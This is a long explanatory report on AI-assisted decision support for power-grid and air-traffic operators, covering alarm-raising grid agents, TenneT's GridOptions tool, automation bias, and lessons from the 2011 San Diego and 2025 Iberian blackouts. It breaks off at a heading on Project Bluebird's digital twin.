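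A program that ranks actions by scoring each one separately would miss the effect of one area on another and the value of waiting, as one example shows. At 7:00, forecasts point to possible incidents in two areas. The first may have trouble around 9:00, and three actions could correct it. The second may have trouble around 8:30, and the only remedy is a preventive action that the operator must start within a couple of minutes. The second area is therefore more urgent, but its forecast may be unreliable, and the preventive action may weaken the first area. At 8:00, a new simulation shows that the problem in the first area has disappeared, so waiting was the best choice there.

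Marot and colleagues also warn that operators who rely on persuasive recommendations for years may lose the expertise they need when the assistant fails. The team therefore recommends regular training and continued manual problem-solving. Their paper is a design proposal and includes no test with operators. For future tests, they suggest measuring what users learn, how well they perform and how usable they find the assistant.

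### Agents that raise an alarm before they fail

If an agent could predict its own failures, operators would not have to supervise it constantly. RTE built its 2021 Learning to Run a Power Network competition around this ability. Under the rules described in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022), each agent ran a simulated grid for a week at a time and could raise an alarm for one of three areas when it had low confidence in its actions. The alarm represented a call to a human operator but did not affect the grid.

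To discourage constant alarms, the designers gave each agent an "attention budget", $\alpha$, with a maximum of 3:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\alpha_t-1 & \text{if the agent raises an alarm}\\ \min(3,\;\alpha_t+\mu) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The increment $\mu$ adds up to 1.5 over a day of 288 steps, and an alarm requires a budget of at least 1. An agent could therefore raise three alarms in quick succession, but only about three every two days in the long run.

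An alarm counted only if it came between 60 and 10 minutes before a blackout. The designers considered earlier alarms too unselective and later ones too late for an operator to study the problem. They set the ideal at 35 minutes. A valid alarm $d$ minutes before the blackout scored

$$100\left(1-\left(\frac{|35-d|}{25}\right)^{2}\right)F$$

where $F$ is 1 if the agent named the right area and about 0.67 if it did not. (The paper prints the formula without the square, but the scores it reports match the squared version.) A blackout without a valid alarm cost 200 points, and a week without a blackout earned 100. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of operating the grid made up the rest.

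The competition attracted 100 participants. The two best agents compare as follows:

| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks completed | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

Before raising an alarm, the winner used a neural network to explore sequences of up to four actions, then simulated the most promising ones. It raised the alarm only if none of them removed the overload. The runner-up mainly reacted to overloads and disconnected lines, without planning ahead in this way. It also used a learned model to estimate whether an alarm was appropriate, with a threshold of 70%. It used up its alarm budget more often than the winner, which suggests that planning helped the winner save alarms for serious trouble.

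Even the winner's warnings would have been hard to use. The two agents raised nine valid alarms between them, but the reported scores imply that they named the right area in only one. In the other eight, an operator would have started looking in the wrong part of the grid. In its three remaining failures, the winner raised the alarm only ten minutes before the blackout, too late to count. Late alarms often followed the sudden loss of an important line.

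The scoring does not include a false-alarm rate. If the winner also averaged 0.63 alarms a day in the 16 weeks it completed, it raised about 70 alarms in weeks without a blackout. Some of these may have been reasonable warnings of trouble that the agent then escaped, but an operator would still have had to respond to them.

Marot and colleagues also tested two simple alarm rules in 24 scenarios. The first raises an alarm when one line is out of service and another is overloaded. The second also simulates further line losses and warns if one would cause a large overload. The table shows how many scenarios produced a successful alarm.

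| Alarm rule | With an agent that does nothing | With an agent that looks for remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Present overloads only | 14 | 10 |
| Present overloads and simulated line losses | 21 | 13 |

Simulation improved the warnings for both agents, but less for the active one. An overload is a good sign of failure when nobody will act on it, but an active agent may find a remedy, and neither alarm rule predicts whether it will.

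No people took part in any of these tests. The budget is a model of an operator's attention, and the results do not show whether a real operator with 35 minutes' warning could have prevented the blackout.

### GridOptions: comparing strategies at TenneT

TenneT has put a comparison tool, GridOptions, into a working control room. It is an optimiser, not a trained agent, but its users do much the same job as someone checking an agent's proposals. *GridOptions Tool*, a 2024 paper by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues for the engineering association CIGRE, describes the first version, which covers part of the Dutch 110 kV grid with nine controllable substations. New solar parks have changed the usual power flows there. Operators use the tool in the evening to prepare for the next day.

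The program narrows down the options in five steps:

1. It calculates the line loadings for every allowed configuration and every time step, both with the grid intact and after each single failure. This step uses the fast DC approximation and considers at most three open busbar couplers.
2. It keeps configurations that stay within the limits for a long time, and makes sure that several are available at each time of day.
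3. It combines them into strategies for the whole day. High loadings and switching operations each carry a cost, and the program finds the cheapest sequences under many different weightings of these costs.
4. It groups the strategies by the substations they use and selects representatives from each group, which leaves about 20 to 30.
5. It checks these with a full AC calculation in PowerFactory, the commercial simulator that TenneT already uses in operations.

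Running all five steps every day took too long, and operators had to understand each unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before they could apply it. TenneT therefore deployed the tool with a fixed shortlist of strategies. Each day, the program runs only the AC check on these strategies, using the new forecast. The team revises the list less often, for example once a month, after evaluating new strategies with the operators. The shortlist may exclude the best strategy for a particular day, but operators can compare familiar strategies more quickly.

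The main screen is a table. For each strategy and hour, it gives the highest loading with the grid intact, the highest loading after any single failure, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark loadings above warning thresholds. The default strategy, with all couplers closed, is the "do nothing" candidate. Operators can then view the loadings of individual lines and drawings of the substations.

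Showing the actual loadings for each strategy gives operators information that a "safe" or "unsafe" label would hide. Koster reports that operators sometimes accept a loading of 100–120% under the N-1 rule for a while, knowing that certain failures would then cause an overload. When they decide whether to accept a loading, the difference between 102% and 119% matters.

### What the 10–20% reduction means

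de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, write that simple strategies from GridOptions could reduce line congestion by 10–20%. Viebahn and colleagues were more specific in the 2024 paper: such strategies can often reduce the *loading of congested lines* by that amount.

The distinction matters because a 10–20% reduction in loading can remove all of the congestion on a line or only part of it. Congestion begins when loading exceeds a limit. If a line is at 115% of its limit, cutting its loading by a tenth leaves it still overloaded at 103.5%, while cutting it by a fifth brings it down to 92% and removes the overload.

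The figure was also calculated from forecasts. Viebahn and colleagues left a detailed analysis of many congested days to a separate article and listed a comparison with real-time data as future work. The figure is good evidence that useful switching strategies exist in this part of the grid, but it does not measure how much congestion operators have avoided by using the tool.

### How TenneT's operators responded

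*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a later evaluation of GridOptions with all eight of its users, who are senior operators. The researchers gave each operator 11 small tasks in the control room and a questionnaire about trust. Three operators then worked freely through broader tasks and rated the tool's usability and their workload. The researchers chose two of these three because they had done especially well in the first round.

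| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Average score | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0 | 3 |

No operator failed a task. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. In the recordings, the three operators in the second round examined the default strategy first and identified the overloaded hours and lines before opening and comparing the alternatives. They sometimes skipped the drawings because they already knew which switches the strategy used.

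These results are encouraging for the interface, but the workload score is weak evidence because it comes from three people who were not under the pressure of a live emergency. The study also made no comparison with operators working without the tool, so it cannot show whether GridOptions improved operators' decisions.

The evaluation of GridOptions also included no case in which the tool offered a poor solution, so it did not test how operators respond to bad advice. Viebahn and colleagues name this as a subject for further tests and note that people might behave differently under a higher workload. Leyli-abadi and colleagues regard GridOptions as a form of "evaluative AI", which gives people evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. They expect this to reduce both excessive trust and excessive distrust, which is plausible because operators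 can compare the favourite option with the alternatives.

Newer accounts of the tool describe much the same technical limits. In 2025, De Jong and colleagues still describe it as restricted to a small area (they count eight substations) and too slow for anything but day-ahead use. Koster calls it an early-stage tool and notes that operators can't steer it, for example by fixing the configuration of one substation and asking for the best options at the others. *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype interface that lets experts guide the optimisation in this way.

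Speed may improve sooner. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) reports that a new TenneT platform runs standard grid security studies at least ten times faster. Faster AC calculations would allow a longer shortlist or more frequent updates, but operators would still need time to understand the additional strategies. A review by NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, finds that existing topology tools generally have minimal user interfaces, which makes them less effective in control rooms.

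### AI4REALNET: one framework for three kinds of network

The European project AI4REALNET is developing assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic. According to Bessa's February 2026 slides, *AINETUS*, it runs from October 2023 to March 2027 and has a budget of just under €4 million. RTE, TenneT, the German and Swiss railways and Portugal's air traffic service work on it with universities and research institutes.

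Its interface, InteractiveAI, began in an earlier project that the French research institute IRT SystemX ran with partners including RTE, according to IRT SystemX's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems*. The screen shows a live view of the network, a timeline of events, risk notifications and suggestions that the operator can adopt. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report to September 2025, describes a service that runs roll-outs with the project's agents and computes key performance indicators (KPIs). Software connectors can pass KPIs and recommendations between the agents and the framework in real time. These parts provide most of what a look-ahead check needs. The simulators are Grid2Op for power, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic.

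The project has also defined 62 KPIs and 12 scenarios for evaluating AI systems. These let researchers assess whether a system is reliable, adaptable and efficient, and how well it works with people, which the KPIs for comparing roll-outs do not. Some tests simulate cyberattacks or equipment failures and measure how well the system recovers.

In the railway version, dispatchers reschedule trains after a disruption by changing their speed, route or platform. Mussi and colleagues describe an assistant that can explore alternative schedules for the dispatcher or check one that the dispatcher suggests. The second use reverses the usual roles of human and program, and it may help preserve dispatchers' skills because they still have to think of a solution.

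In air traffic control, supervisors split a busy sector of airspace between controllers or merge quiet ones, depending on traffic and available staff. They currently collect the information for these decisions from several systems. The proposed assistant would predict when the sectors need to change and recommend a plan or carry it out automatically. A good plan must balance the controllers' workload against flight time and fuel use, so a supervisor needs more than one KPI to judge it.

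The CORDIS report describes methods for measuring workload, trust and user experience with InteractiveAI, but gives no results from operators. According to Bessa's slides, the project planned to integrate its components at RTE in April 2026 and release new software in March and September. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that the power-grid assistant AINETUS is becoming an open-source project at LF Energy, a foundation for energy software. These are steps towards a test in a control room, but don't yet show how operators use the predictions.

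### Language models that run grid studies

Another way to reduce manual work is to let engineers request simulations in ordinary language. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) of RTE connected language-model agents to pypowsybl, an open-source grid simulator that RTE uses internally. An engineer might ask what would happen if a certain line failed. In the intended workflow, one agent turns the question into a plan for the engineer to approve, and other agents then run the simulations and summarise the results.

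The simulator calculates the flows, so the language model does not have to estimate them. The model can still set up the wrong study or summarise the right one badly. A full test of single failures produces more output than a language model can easily process. The software therefore filters out some results and combines others before passing them to the model, though the details remain available on request. An engineer who reads only the summary depends on both the filter and the model to keep the important failures. One safeguard is a function that exports the study as a program, which a colleague can inspect and rerun.

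In preliminary tests, the agent completed a multi-step failure analysis on standard test systems and on full-size RTE grids. Picault and Goubet report no accuracy figures and still plan to run user studies. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) finds similar gaps, including weak human oversight and a lack of standard tests for trustworthiness, in power systems and three other engineering fields.

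### Evidence on decisions, workload and over-reliance

Researchers have to compare people who use an assistant with people who do not to find out whether it improves decisions, and some of the closest evidence comes from simulated industrial plants. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) asked 47 participants to deal with faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, with or without AI support. The system combined a model based on expert knowledge with a reinforcement-learning agent. It identified the fault and recommended a procedure with specific values. The researchers collected questionnaires, eye-tracking data, smartwatch measurements and records of participants' actions. They report that the support reduced perceived workload and improved situational awareness in the scenarios tested.

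Abbas and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students used a support system to identify the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. The system reduced errors and decision time by 25% each and raised decision accuracy by 18%. The students also reported less mental effort. They had been trained and had passed a qualification test, but were not working operators.

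Both experiments suggest that good advice can help people under pressure. Neither isolates the effect of showing predicted outcomes, because participants mainly received a diagnosis or a procedure to follow. A test of the look-ahead check would give both groups the same recommendation and show only one group the simulated results for the alternatives. Working operators saw simulated alternatives in the GridOptions evaluation, but it had no comparison group.

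Average accuracy can also conceal over-reliance. People who trust automation too much may accept a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because no alarm has sounded. Researchers call this automation bias. Suppose a share $p$ of an agent's recommendations is right. The operator corrects a share $c$ of the wrong ones and replaces a share $u$ of the right ones with something worse. The share of good decisions is then

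$$p(1-u)+(1-p)\,c$$

An operator who accepts every recommendation makes good decisions with frequency $p$, the fraction of the agent's recommendations that are good. Reviewing the recommendations improves on this only if $(1-p)\,c>p\,u$, where $c$ is the fraction of bad recommendations the operator catches and $u$ is the fraction of good ones the operator wrongly overrules. If the agent is right 90% of the time, an operator who wrongly overrules 5% of its good recommendations has to catch more than 45% of the bad ones to do better than accepting everything.

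Suppose operators make good decisions 80% of the time alone and 90% of the time with this agent. The agent has clearly helped, but the operators may simply be accepting everything it recommends, in which case their review adds no protection against its mistakes. A trial can detect this only if it includes some wrong recommendations and reports $c$ and $u$ separately.

An alarm agent creates the other kind of risk. The competition winner gave no valid warning before three of its eight blackouts. An operator who had stopped watching the grid because the agent raised no alarm would have had little chance of preventing them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Hupont, De Moor and colleagues explain that this includes interfaces that help operators recognise when to intervene and that address automation bias. The requirement makes measurements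 of $c$ and $u$ more useful, because having a human in the control room does not show that the oversight works.

Operators may also trust an assistant too little. Swissgrid (2026), the Swiss grid operator, reports that it gave its specialists a prototype tool for activating control energy, the reserve power that keeps supply and demand in balance. They had done this job for decades and doubted that a machine could do it better. They hardly used the prototype, partly because it took too much time. Swissgrid says the tool now activates control energy automatically while operators keep an overview of the grid. The time a check takes thus affects whether operators do it at all, and automating the task removes both the delay and the individual approvals.

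Control-room trials could fill several of these gaps. The GridOptions evaluation measured how operators use an interface when the options are sound and there is no emergency. Trials have yet to test working operators with a misleading forecast, a wrong recommendation and only a few minutes to decide. Repeating such a test after a year of regular use, with the assistant switched off for some tasks, would also show whether the operators had kept the skills Marot and colleagues fear they might lose.

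## Blackouts that look-ahead studies did not foresee

A control room would vet an agent's switching proposal with the same kind of study that its engineers already run, which grid operators call a security study. The blackouts described here are relevant for that reason, although neither involved a trained agent. A next-day study uses forecasts of demand, generation and planned outages to look for problems. A real-time study repeats the N-1 check every few minutes using live measurements.

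A look-ahead study can fail an operator in three ways. The model may omit the part of the system where the trouble starts, nobody may read the output of an adequate model, or the grid may collapse before anyone can run a study and act on it. These failures need different remedies, since a better model does not help if nobody reads its output. All three occurred in the 2011 blackout in Arizona and California. For the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, there is strong evidence that events moved too fast for operators to respond, but little evidence about the models.

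### Eleven minutes in September 2011

On 8 September 2011, a technician in Arizona was isolating equipment on the 500 kV line from Hassayampa to North Gila, which carried power west towards San Diego. He skipped a step, an electric arc formed, and protection equipment automatically disconnected, or "tripped", the line. FERC and NERC (2012), the US energy regulator and the body responsible for North American grid reliability standards, reconstructed the cascade that followed. The grid should have survived the loss of the line under the N-1 rule. The same line had tripped two months earlier without starting a cascade.

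Power reached the San Diego area by three parallel routes: this southern line, a northern corridor of five 230 kV lines called Path 44, and, between them, the lower-voltage networks of the Imperial Irrigation District and a federal power agency. When the southern line tripped, most of its power moved to Path 44, and about 23% went through the lower-voltage networks. An automatic scheme would disconnect Path 44 if its current stayed above 8,000 amps.

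| Time | Event | Current on Path 44 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | The Hassayampa–North Gila line trips | 5,900 amps |
| 15:28:16 | Two transformers at Coachella Valley trip within a second of each other | 6,600 amps |
| 15:32:10 | The Ramon transformer trips, and the District loses 444 MW of demand within two minutes | 7,200 amps, after a peak of 7,800 |
| 15:35:40 to 15:37:41 | Six more transformers and a power plant trip | 7,800 amps |
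| 15:37:55 | A 161 kV line in the District trips | 8,400 amps |
| 15:37:58 | A protection scheme disconnects 432 MW of generation in Mexico | 9,500 amps |
| 15:38:21 | The automatic scheme cuts Path 44 | none |

Seventeen seconds later, San Diego and the neighbouring parts of Arizona and Mexico lost power. The blackout affected about 2.7 million customers, but more people than that, because each electricity meter counts as one customer. San Diego's utility took 12 hours to reconnect everyone.

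### What the models left out

The Coachella Valley transformers linked the District's 230 kV and 92 kV networks. Before the fault they carried about 83% of their normal rating. Losing the Arizona line raised this to 130%, just above the 127% at which their relays were set to trip. In the District's studies, losing that line had no effect on these transformers.

The District, its neighbours and the regional coordinator did not assess whether a distant failure could overload these transformers, largely because operators treated equipment with a low-voltage side below 100 kV as local. Some earlier studies had indicated that the transformers mattered to the wider grid, because they ran in parallel with much larger lines.

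This kind of omission tends to make a grid look safer than it is. An N-1 study is used to find the highest loading after each failure, and leaving out an element can never raise that maximum. Path 44 jumped from 1,293 MW to 2,362 MW when the southern line tripped, against a limit of 2,500 MW in that situation, so a study that checked only the large corridors would have shown no immediate overload. The limit on the southern line had the same omission. The line was carrying only 78% of its permitted 1,800 MW, yet FERC and NERC found a wide range of permitted flows at which its loss would trip the transformers.

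Several companies' studies also did not adequately account for outages, generation and expected demand on neighbouring networks. During live operation, the District also could not see that the Arizona line had tripped, and California's grid operator could not see that the District's transformers had tripped.

The studies also neglected protection equipment. Nobody had examined how the scheme that cut Path 44 would affect the surrounding grid. California's operators were trying to bring the path back below 2,500 MW and believed they had 30 minutes, but the scheme did not wait that long to cut it. A simulator that includes the lines but not their relays can predict a long overload when the relays on the real grid would disconnect the lines within seconds.

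The investigators' replay suggests what a fuller model could have shown. They adjusted a standard regional model until it matched the measurements, reproduced the whole sequence, and then changed one condition at a time. With 600 MW more generation at Imperial Valley, near San Diego, and 600 MW less in Arizona, loading on the Coachella Valley transformers would have reached only about 111% after the line tripped. In another run, the protection scheme disconnected a tie line but left the Mexican generators running. Path 44 then settled at 7,730 amps, and San Diego would probably have kept its power.

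The replay is good evidence that the simulation methods were adequate once the model included the missing equipment and data. It is weaker evidence that a daily study could have been as accurate, because the investigators had eight months and more than 20 gigabytes of records from across the region.

### A correct warning that nobody read

Forty-four minutes before the line tripped, the District's real-time study showed that if one Coachella Valley transformer failed, the other would overload beyond its trip point. The operator was not monitoring the results. The District's operators did not keep the display visible, and its alarms made no sound. FERC and NERC conclude that reducing the load on the transformers at that stage could have lessened the severe effects of losing the line.

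The study had not predicted the actual event because it simulated the loss of a transformer rather than the loss of a line in Arizona. But lowering the load on the transformers would have helped in both cases. People can still use an incomplete model to find the right remedy if they read the results.

Operators also missed information during the cascade. At the regional coordinator, which could issue orders to all the companies involved, an operator noticed the two transformers trip but was concentrating on when the Arizona line would return. The line's owner had promised to restore it within minutes. The people who made that promise had not seen the measurement showing that the voltages at the line's two ends were too far out of step to reconnect it safely. Using a simulation, investigators found that too little generation was available to correct this. The coordinator issued no orders during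 the 11 minutes.

### A remedy that needed ten minutes

The District had foreseen part of the cascade in its next-day plan. It predicted that if both Coachella Valley transformers tripped, the Ramon transformer would trip too and the tie line to San Diego would overload. It planned to start gas turbines and ask for changes in generation elsewhere, but only after the first two transformers had failed.

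Even the fastest turbines needed about ten minutes to reach full output. The Ramon transformer lasted just under four. With its trip as the deadline, the "last time to decide" discussed for control rooms works out as

$$t_{\text{last}}=15{:}32{:}10-10\text{ min}=15{:}22{:}10$$

which is more than five minutes *before* the Arizona line failed. The only way to use the turbines in time was to start them as a precaution. The District even had more time than it had planned for. It believed the Ramon relay would trip at 120% of the normal rating, but the actual setting was 207%. With the intended setting, the transformer would have tripped almost immediately.

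The same mistake is possible in a look-ahead check of an agent's proposal. If a roll-out relies on a later correction, it has to include the time the correction takes. Otherwise a plan can look safe because the simulated turbines start instantly.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout began with excessive voltage, not an overloaded line. An expert panel describes it as the first blackout of this kind and the most severe on the European grid in over 20 years. The panel's 49 members came from grid companies, regional coordination centres and regulators. Their findings appear in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators.

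Operators control voltage largely through reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering energy. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce it, which pushes the voltage up. Generators can absorb it, as can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect when the voltage is too high. Most Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output:

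$$Q=kP$$

Suppose a solar plant absorbs reactive power $Q = kP$, where $P$ is its output and $k$ is a constant. If $k$ is 0.2, cutting output from 100 MW to 50 MW halves the absorption from 20 to 10 Mvar, even if the voltage is already rising.

Between 12:03 and 12:22, operators dealt with two episodes in which power and voltage oscillated. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Spanish and French operators reduced exports and reconnected lines inside Spain. This damped the oscillations but also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. According to ENTSO-E's panel, the voltage was still within the operating range. Operators had disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and the rest had to be switched manually.

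The voltage then began to climb. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, so they absorbed less reactive power. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, followed within two seconds by 928 MW across several provinces. Each loss further reduced the absorption of reactive power, which raised the voltage and tripped more plants. Power Magazine puts the total loss at more than 2.5 GW in roughly 78 seconds. Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it was meant mainly for generation shortages and could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. More than 50 million people lost power.

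### What the Iberian studies can and cannot explain

Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), a summary of the panel's earlier factual report, notes that the regional coordination centres detected no N-1 violations during operational planning before the blackout. Digital Substation likewise reports that the coordination calculations showed an N-1 secure system that morning.

The panel's summary of root causes lists weak voltage control, small safety margins, manually operated reactors and generators that disconnected, but not a faulty planning model. An N-1 result can be correct and the grid can still collapse when many plants, not just one, change their output within a minute. Bialek (2026) comes closer to blaming the analysis in *Iberian blackout*, where he gives overlooked interactions between oscillations and voltage stability as the direct cause.

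Several of the inputs are open to doubt. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says its daily calculations assumed that all generators met their voltage-control obligations. The panel found that several large conventional generators did not match the requested reactive power as often as the rules required, so a study that assumed full compliance would have overestimated how much reactive power they could absorb. Some plants also had protection settings that disconnected them at lower voltages than the rules allowed, so a simulation that used the official limits would have kept them connected too long. Operators could not see most of the rooftop solar, and some of it tripped as the voltage rose. None of this establishes what a corrected study would have predicted on the day.

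EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) raises further questions about the day-ahead study. EPRI is a US research institute. Iberdrola and Endesa, which have power plants in Spain, paid for the review. In the study, two generators were required to control voltage in the south-west. One became unavailable the night before, and Red Eléctrica did not schedule a replacement. The number of large generators controlling voltage that day was the lowest of the year so far. EPRI also notes that the investigation reports do not give the network layout used in the study or say which lines it assumed operators would reconnect. If operators reconnected more lines than the study assumed, its voltage forecast no longer applied.

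Speed is the clearest problem. EPRI notes that control-room study tools typically run every 5 or 10 minutes, or when an event or an operator triggers them. With a five-minute cycle, a scheduled run has only about a one-in-four chance of starting in a given 78 seconds. By then the operators needed automatic equipment, since no one could have read a set of roll-outs and chosen between them in time.

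The operators had more time earlier, when they acted against the oscillations at least ten minutes before the final voltage rise, and in principle they could have simulated those measures first. The result would have depended on the choice of KPI. A check of damping alone would have favoured the actions that raised the voltage, and a check of the voltage might also have passed them, because the voltage stayed within the permitted range. A stress test would have revealed more, by simulating what happens to the voltage if renewable output falls by 500 MW in the next minute.

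Such a test would have been reasonable, because six days earlier the voltage in the south-west had risen by around 20 kV in less than two minutes as solar output and cross-border flows changed. The test would have needed a model of voltage over time, which the DC approximation does not provide. It is unclear what simulations the Spanish operators could have run, because EPRI found no public account of the tools in their control room. On the morning of the blackout they made more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage, far too many for anyone to study each one without rushing.

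### Recommendations and what followed

The American investigation led to 27 recommendations, according to WECC's *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response*. They included sharing data with neighbours, studying failures outside a company's own network, modelling lower-voltage equipment where it affects the main grid, and testing how protection schemes interact. By the time FERC and NERC published their report, the District already required operators to keep the real-time results on display, and California's grid operator was already receiving loading data from the Coachella Valley transformers. In 2014 the Arizona line's owner agreed to a $3.25 million settlement, according to *Arizona utility fined $3.25 million over 2011 blackout* (2014).

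FERC and NERC also found that poor planning and poor awareness of live conditions contributed to the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, which affected about 50 million people. Eight years later, these weaknesses remained in some places despite the lessons of that blackout, which is a reason to be cautious about how much a list of recommendations achieves.

The European panel wants generators to respond to voltage directly, grid companies to switch shunt reactors automatically, and Spain to apply the European voltage range of 380–420 kV in place of its own upper limit of 435 kV. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports a recommendation that operators allow for rapid voltage changes both in planning and in real time, with sufficient reactive reserves and suitable alarms. Existing thresholds could miss such changes.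 The Spanish overvoltage did not count as a voltage violation on the European incident scale because it lasted 16 seconds and the scale requires more than 30, according to an extract from the final report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

Other recommendations would improve the simulators. Grid companies would share models of how their systems behave during oscillations, check generators' real protection settings, and save a common model of the grid immediately after a major event, which would make the event easier to replay.

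Spain had already revised its operating procedures on 12 June 2025 to let renewable plants help control voltage, according to pv Europe. Red Eléctrica denies that it failed and says many of the panel's other measures are in place or under way in Spain. The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether grid companies carry them out.

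## Air traffic control: replaying real traffic and testing AI controllers

Air traffic controllers already use software to check their instructions, which they call clearances, before giving them. When a controller is considering telling a pilot to climb, turn or change speed, a program can project the aircraft's new path, compare it with the paths of other flights and display any conflict. Engineers call this test a what-if probe.

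In this check, the person proposes the action and the program only predicts the result. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that today's tools predict flight paths and conflicts but do not suggest what to do about them. Their project, Bluebird, is developing agents that choose clearances themselves.

### Trying out a clearance before speaking it

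NATS, which runs most of Britain's air traffic control, introduced a system called iFACTS at its Swanwick control centre at the end of 2011. According to NATS, it lets controllers look up to 18 minutes ahead. Before the launch, FlightGlobal reported that a controller about to change an aircraft's level would click to see the potential conflicts, then decide whether to give the clearance. The system also warns the controller when an aircraft departs from its clearance, because the prediction then no longer applies. In the United States, according to *Assessing URET Benefits for Airspace Users*, the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) modelled trajectories from flight plans and radar tracks, and controllers could use it to check a clearance before issuing it.

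The test itself is simple. Aircraft at these heights must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If $x(t)$ is the horizontal distance between two aircraft and $z(t)$ the vertical distance, let

$$S(t)=\max\left(\frac{x(t)}{5\text{ nautical miles}},\;\frac{z(t)}{1{,}000\text{ feet}}\right)$$

The probe reports a conflict if $S$ falls below 1 at any time before the horizon.

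In an invented example, Flight A is at 30,000 feet and its pilot asks to climb to 36,000. Flight B is cruising at 34,000 feet on a crossing path, and the two will be less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally between 5.5 and 6.5 minutes from now. The table gives the smallest vertical gap during that minute for three clearances and two rates of climb, assuming the controller gives no further instructions.

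| Clearance for flight A | Gap if A climbs at 1,000 feet a minute | Gap if A climbs at 800 feet a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 30,000 feet | 4,000 feet | 4,000 feet |
| Climb to 36,000 feet | 1,500 feet | 400 feet |
| Climb to 33,000 feet | 1,000 feet | 1,000 feet |

If the program assumes 1,000 feet a minute, it reports no conflict for any of the three. But a heavily loaded aircraft may climb more slowly, and on the direct climb A would then pass B with a gap of only 400 feet. The climb to 33,000 feet is safe at either rate, and the controller can clear A to go higher once the paths have crossed.

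Real tools have this weakness. They use standard performance values for each type of aircraft, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European partnership for air traffic research. NATS, Thales and Airbus have investigated replacing these values with predictions that each aircraft's computer sends to the ground.

There is little evidence on how much what-if probes help. NATS credits iFACTS with more capacity, better safety, fewer delays and lower emissions, but this is the operator's own account. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced conflict detection and resolution support tools ease complex traffic management tasks* estimates a gain in controller productivity of 1.6% to 5.6% for high-altitude traffic and 0.7% near airports, with about 4% more capacity on average. These estimates cover a package that includes conflict detection, electronic coordination between controllers and "what-else"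 tools, which look for alternatives to the clearance a controller has in mind. They do not isolate the effect of testing a clearance first.

### Project Bluebird: where replay stops and simulation starts

Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Its work so far tests agents before deployment, whereas iFACTS helps controllers as they make decisions about real aircraft. Both depend on predicting where aircraft will go, but Bluebird has to predict traffic across a whole sector while an agent controls it.

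*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin of the high-altitude airspace that London Area Control manages from Swanwick. Its records go back to 2016 and cover more than 20 million flights. They include radar positions about every six seconds, flight plans, weather and controllers' clearances. A live feed can also supply current traffic.

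The airspace consists of 32 basic sectors, which NATS combines into 5 to 15 working sectors depending on traffic. During a test, the agent controls one or more sectors while aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded flights. When the agent's sector takes control of an aircraft, the twin stops using that aircraft's recorded positions and calculates its movements from the agent's clearances. The twin keeps simulating the aircraft until the flight leaves the airspace.

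The switch is necessary because a recording reflects the original controller's decisions. Suppose the controller turned a flight left at 10:04 to keep it away from another aircraft. If the agent instead keeps the other aircraft at a lower altitude, the first flight has no reason to turn, so a model has to replace its recorded path after 10:04.

The replayed traffic outside the sector cannot respond to the agent's actions. If the agent hands over a flight two minutes late, the recorded aircraft in the next sector still fly as they did on the day, although a real controller might have moved one of them. An apparent conflict there may therefore exist only because the traffic is replayed. The twin lets people control neighbouring sectors during a test, which restores the missing reactions but uses less of the recording.

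The twin can also simulate the aircraft while issuing the recorded clearances, which is the most direct check on the simulator. Because the instructions match the real ones, any difference between the simulated and recorded paths must come from the data or the simulator, not from an agent's choices.

### A range of possible flights

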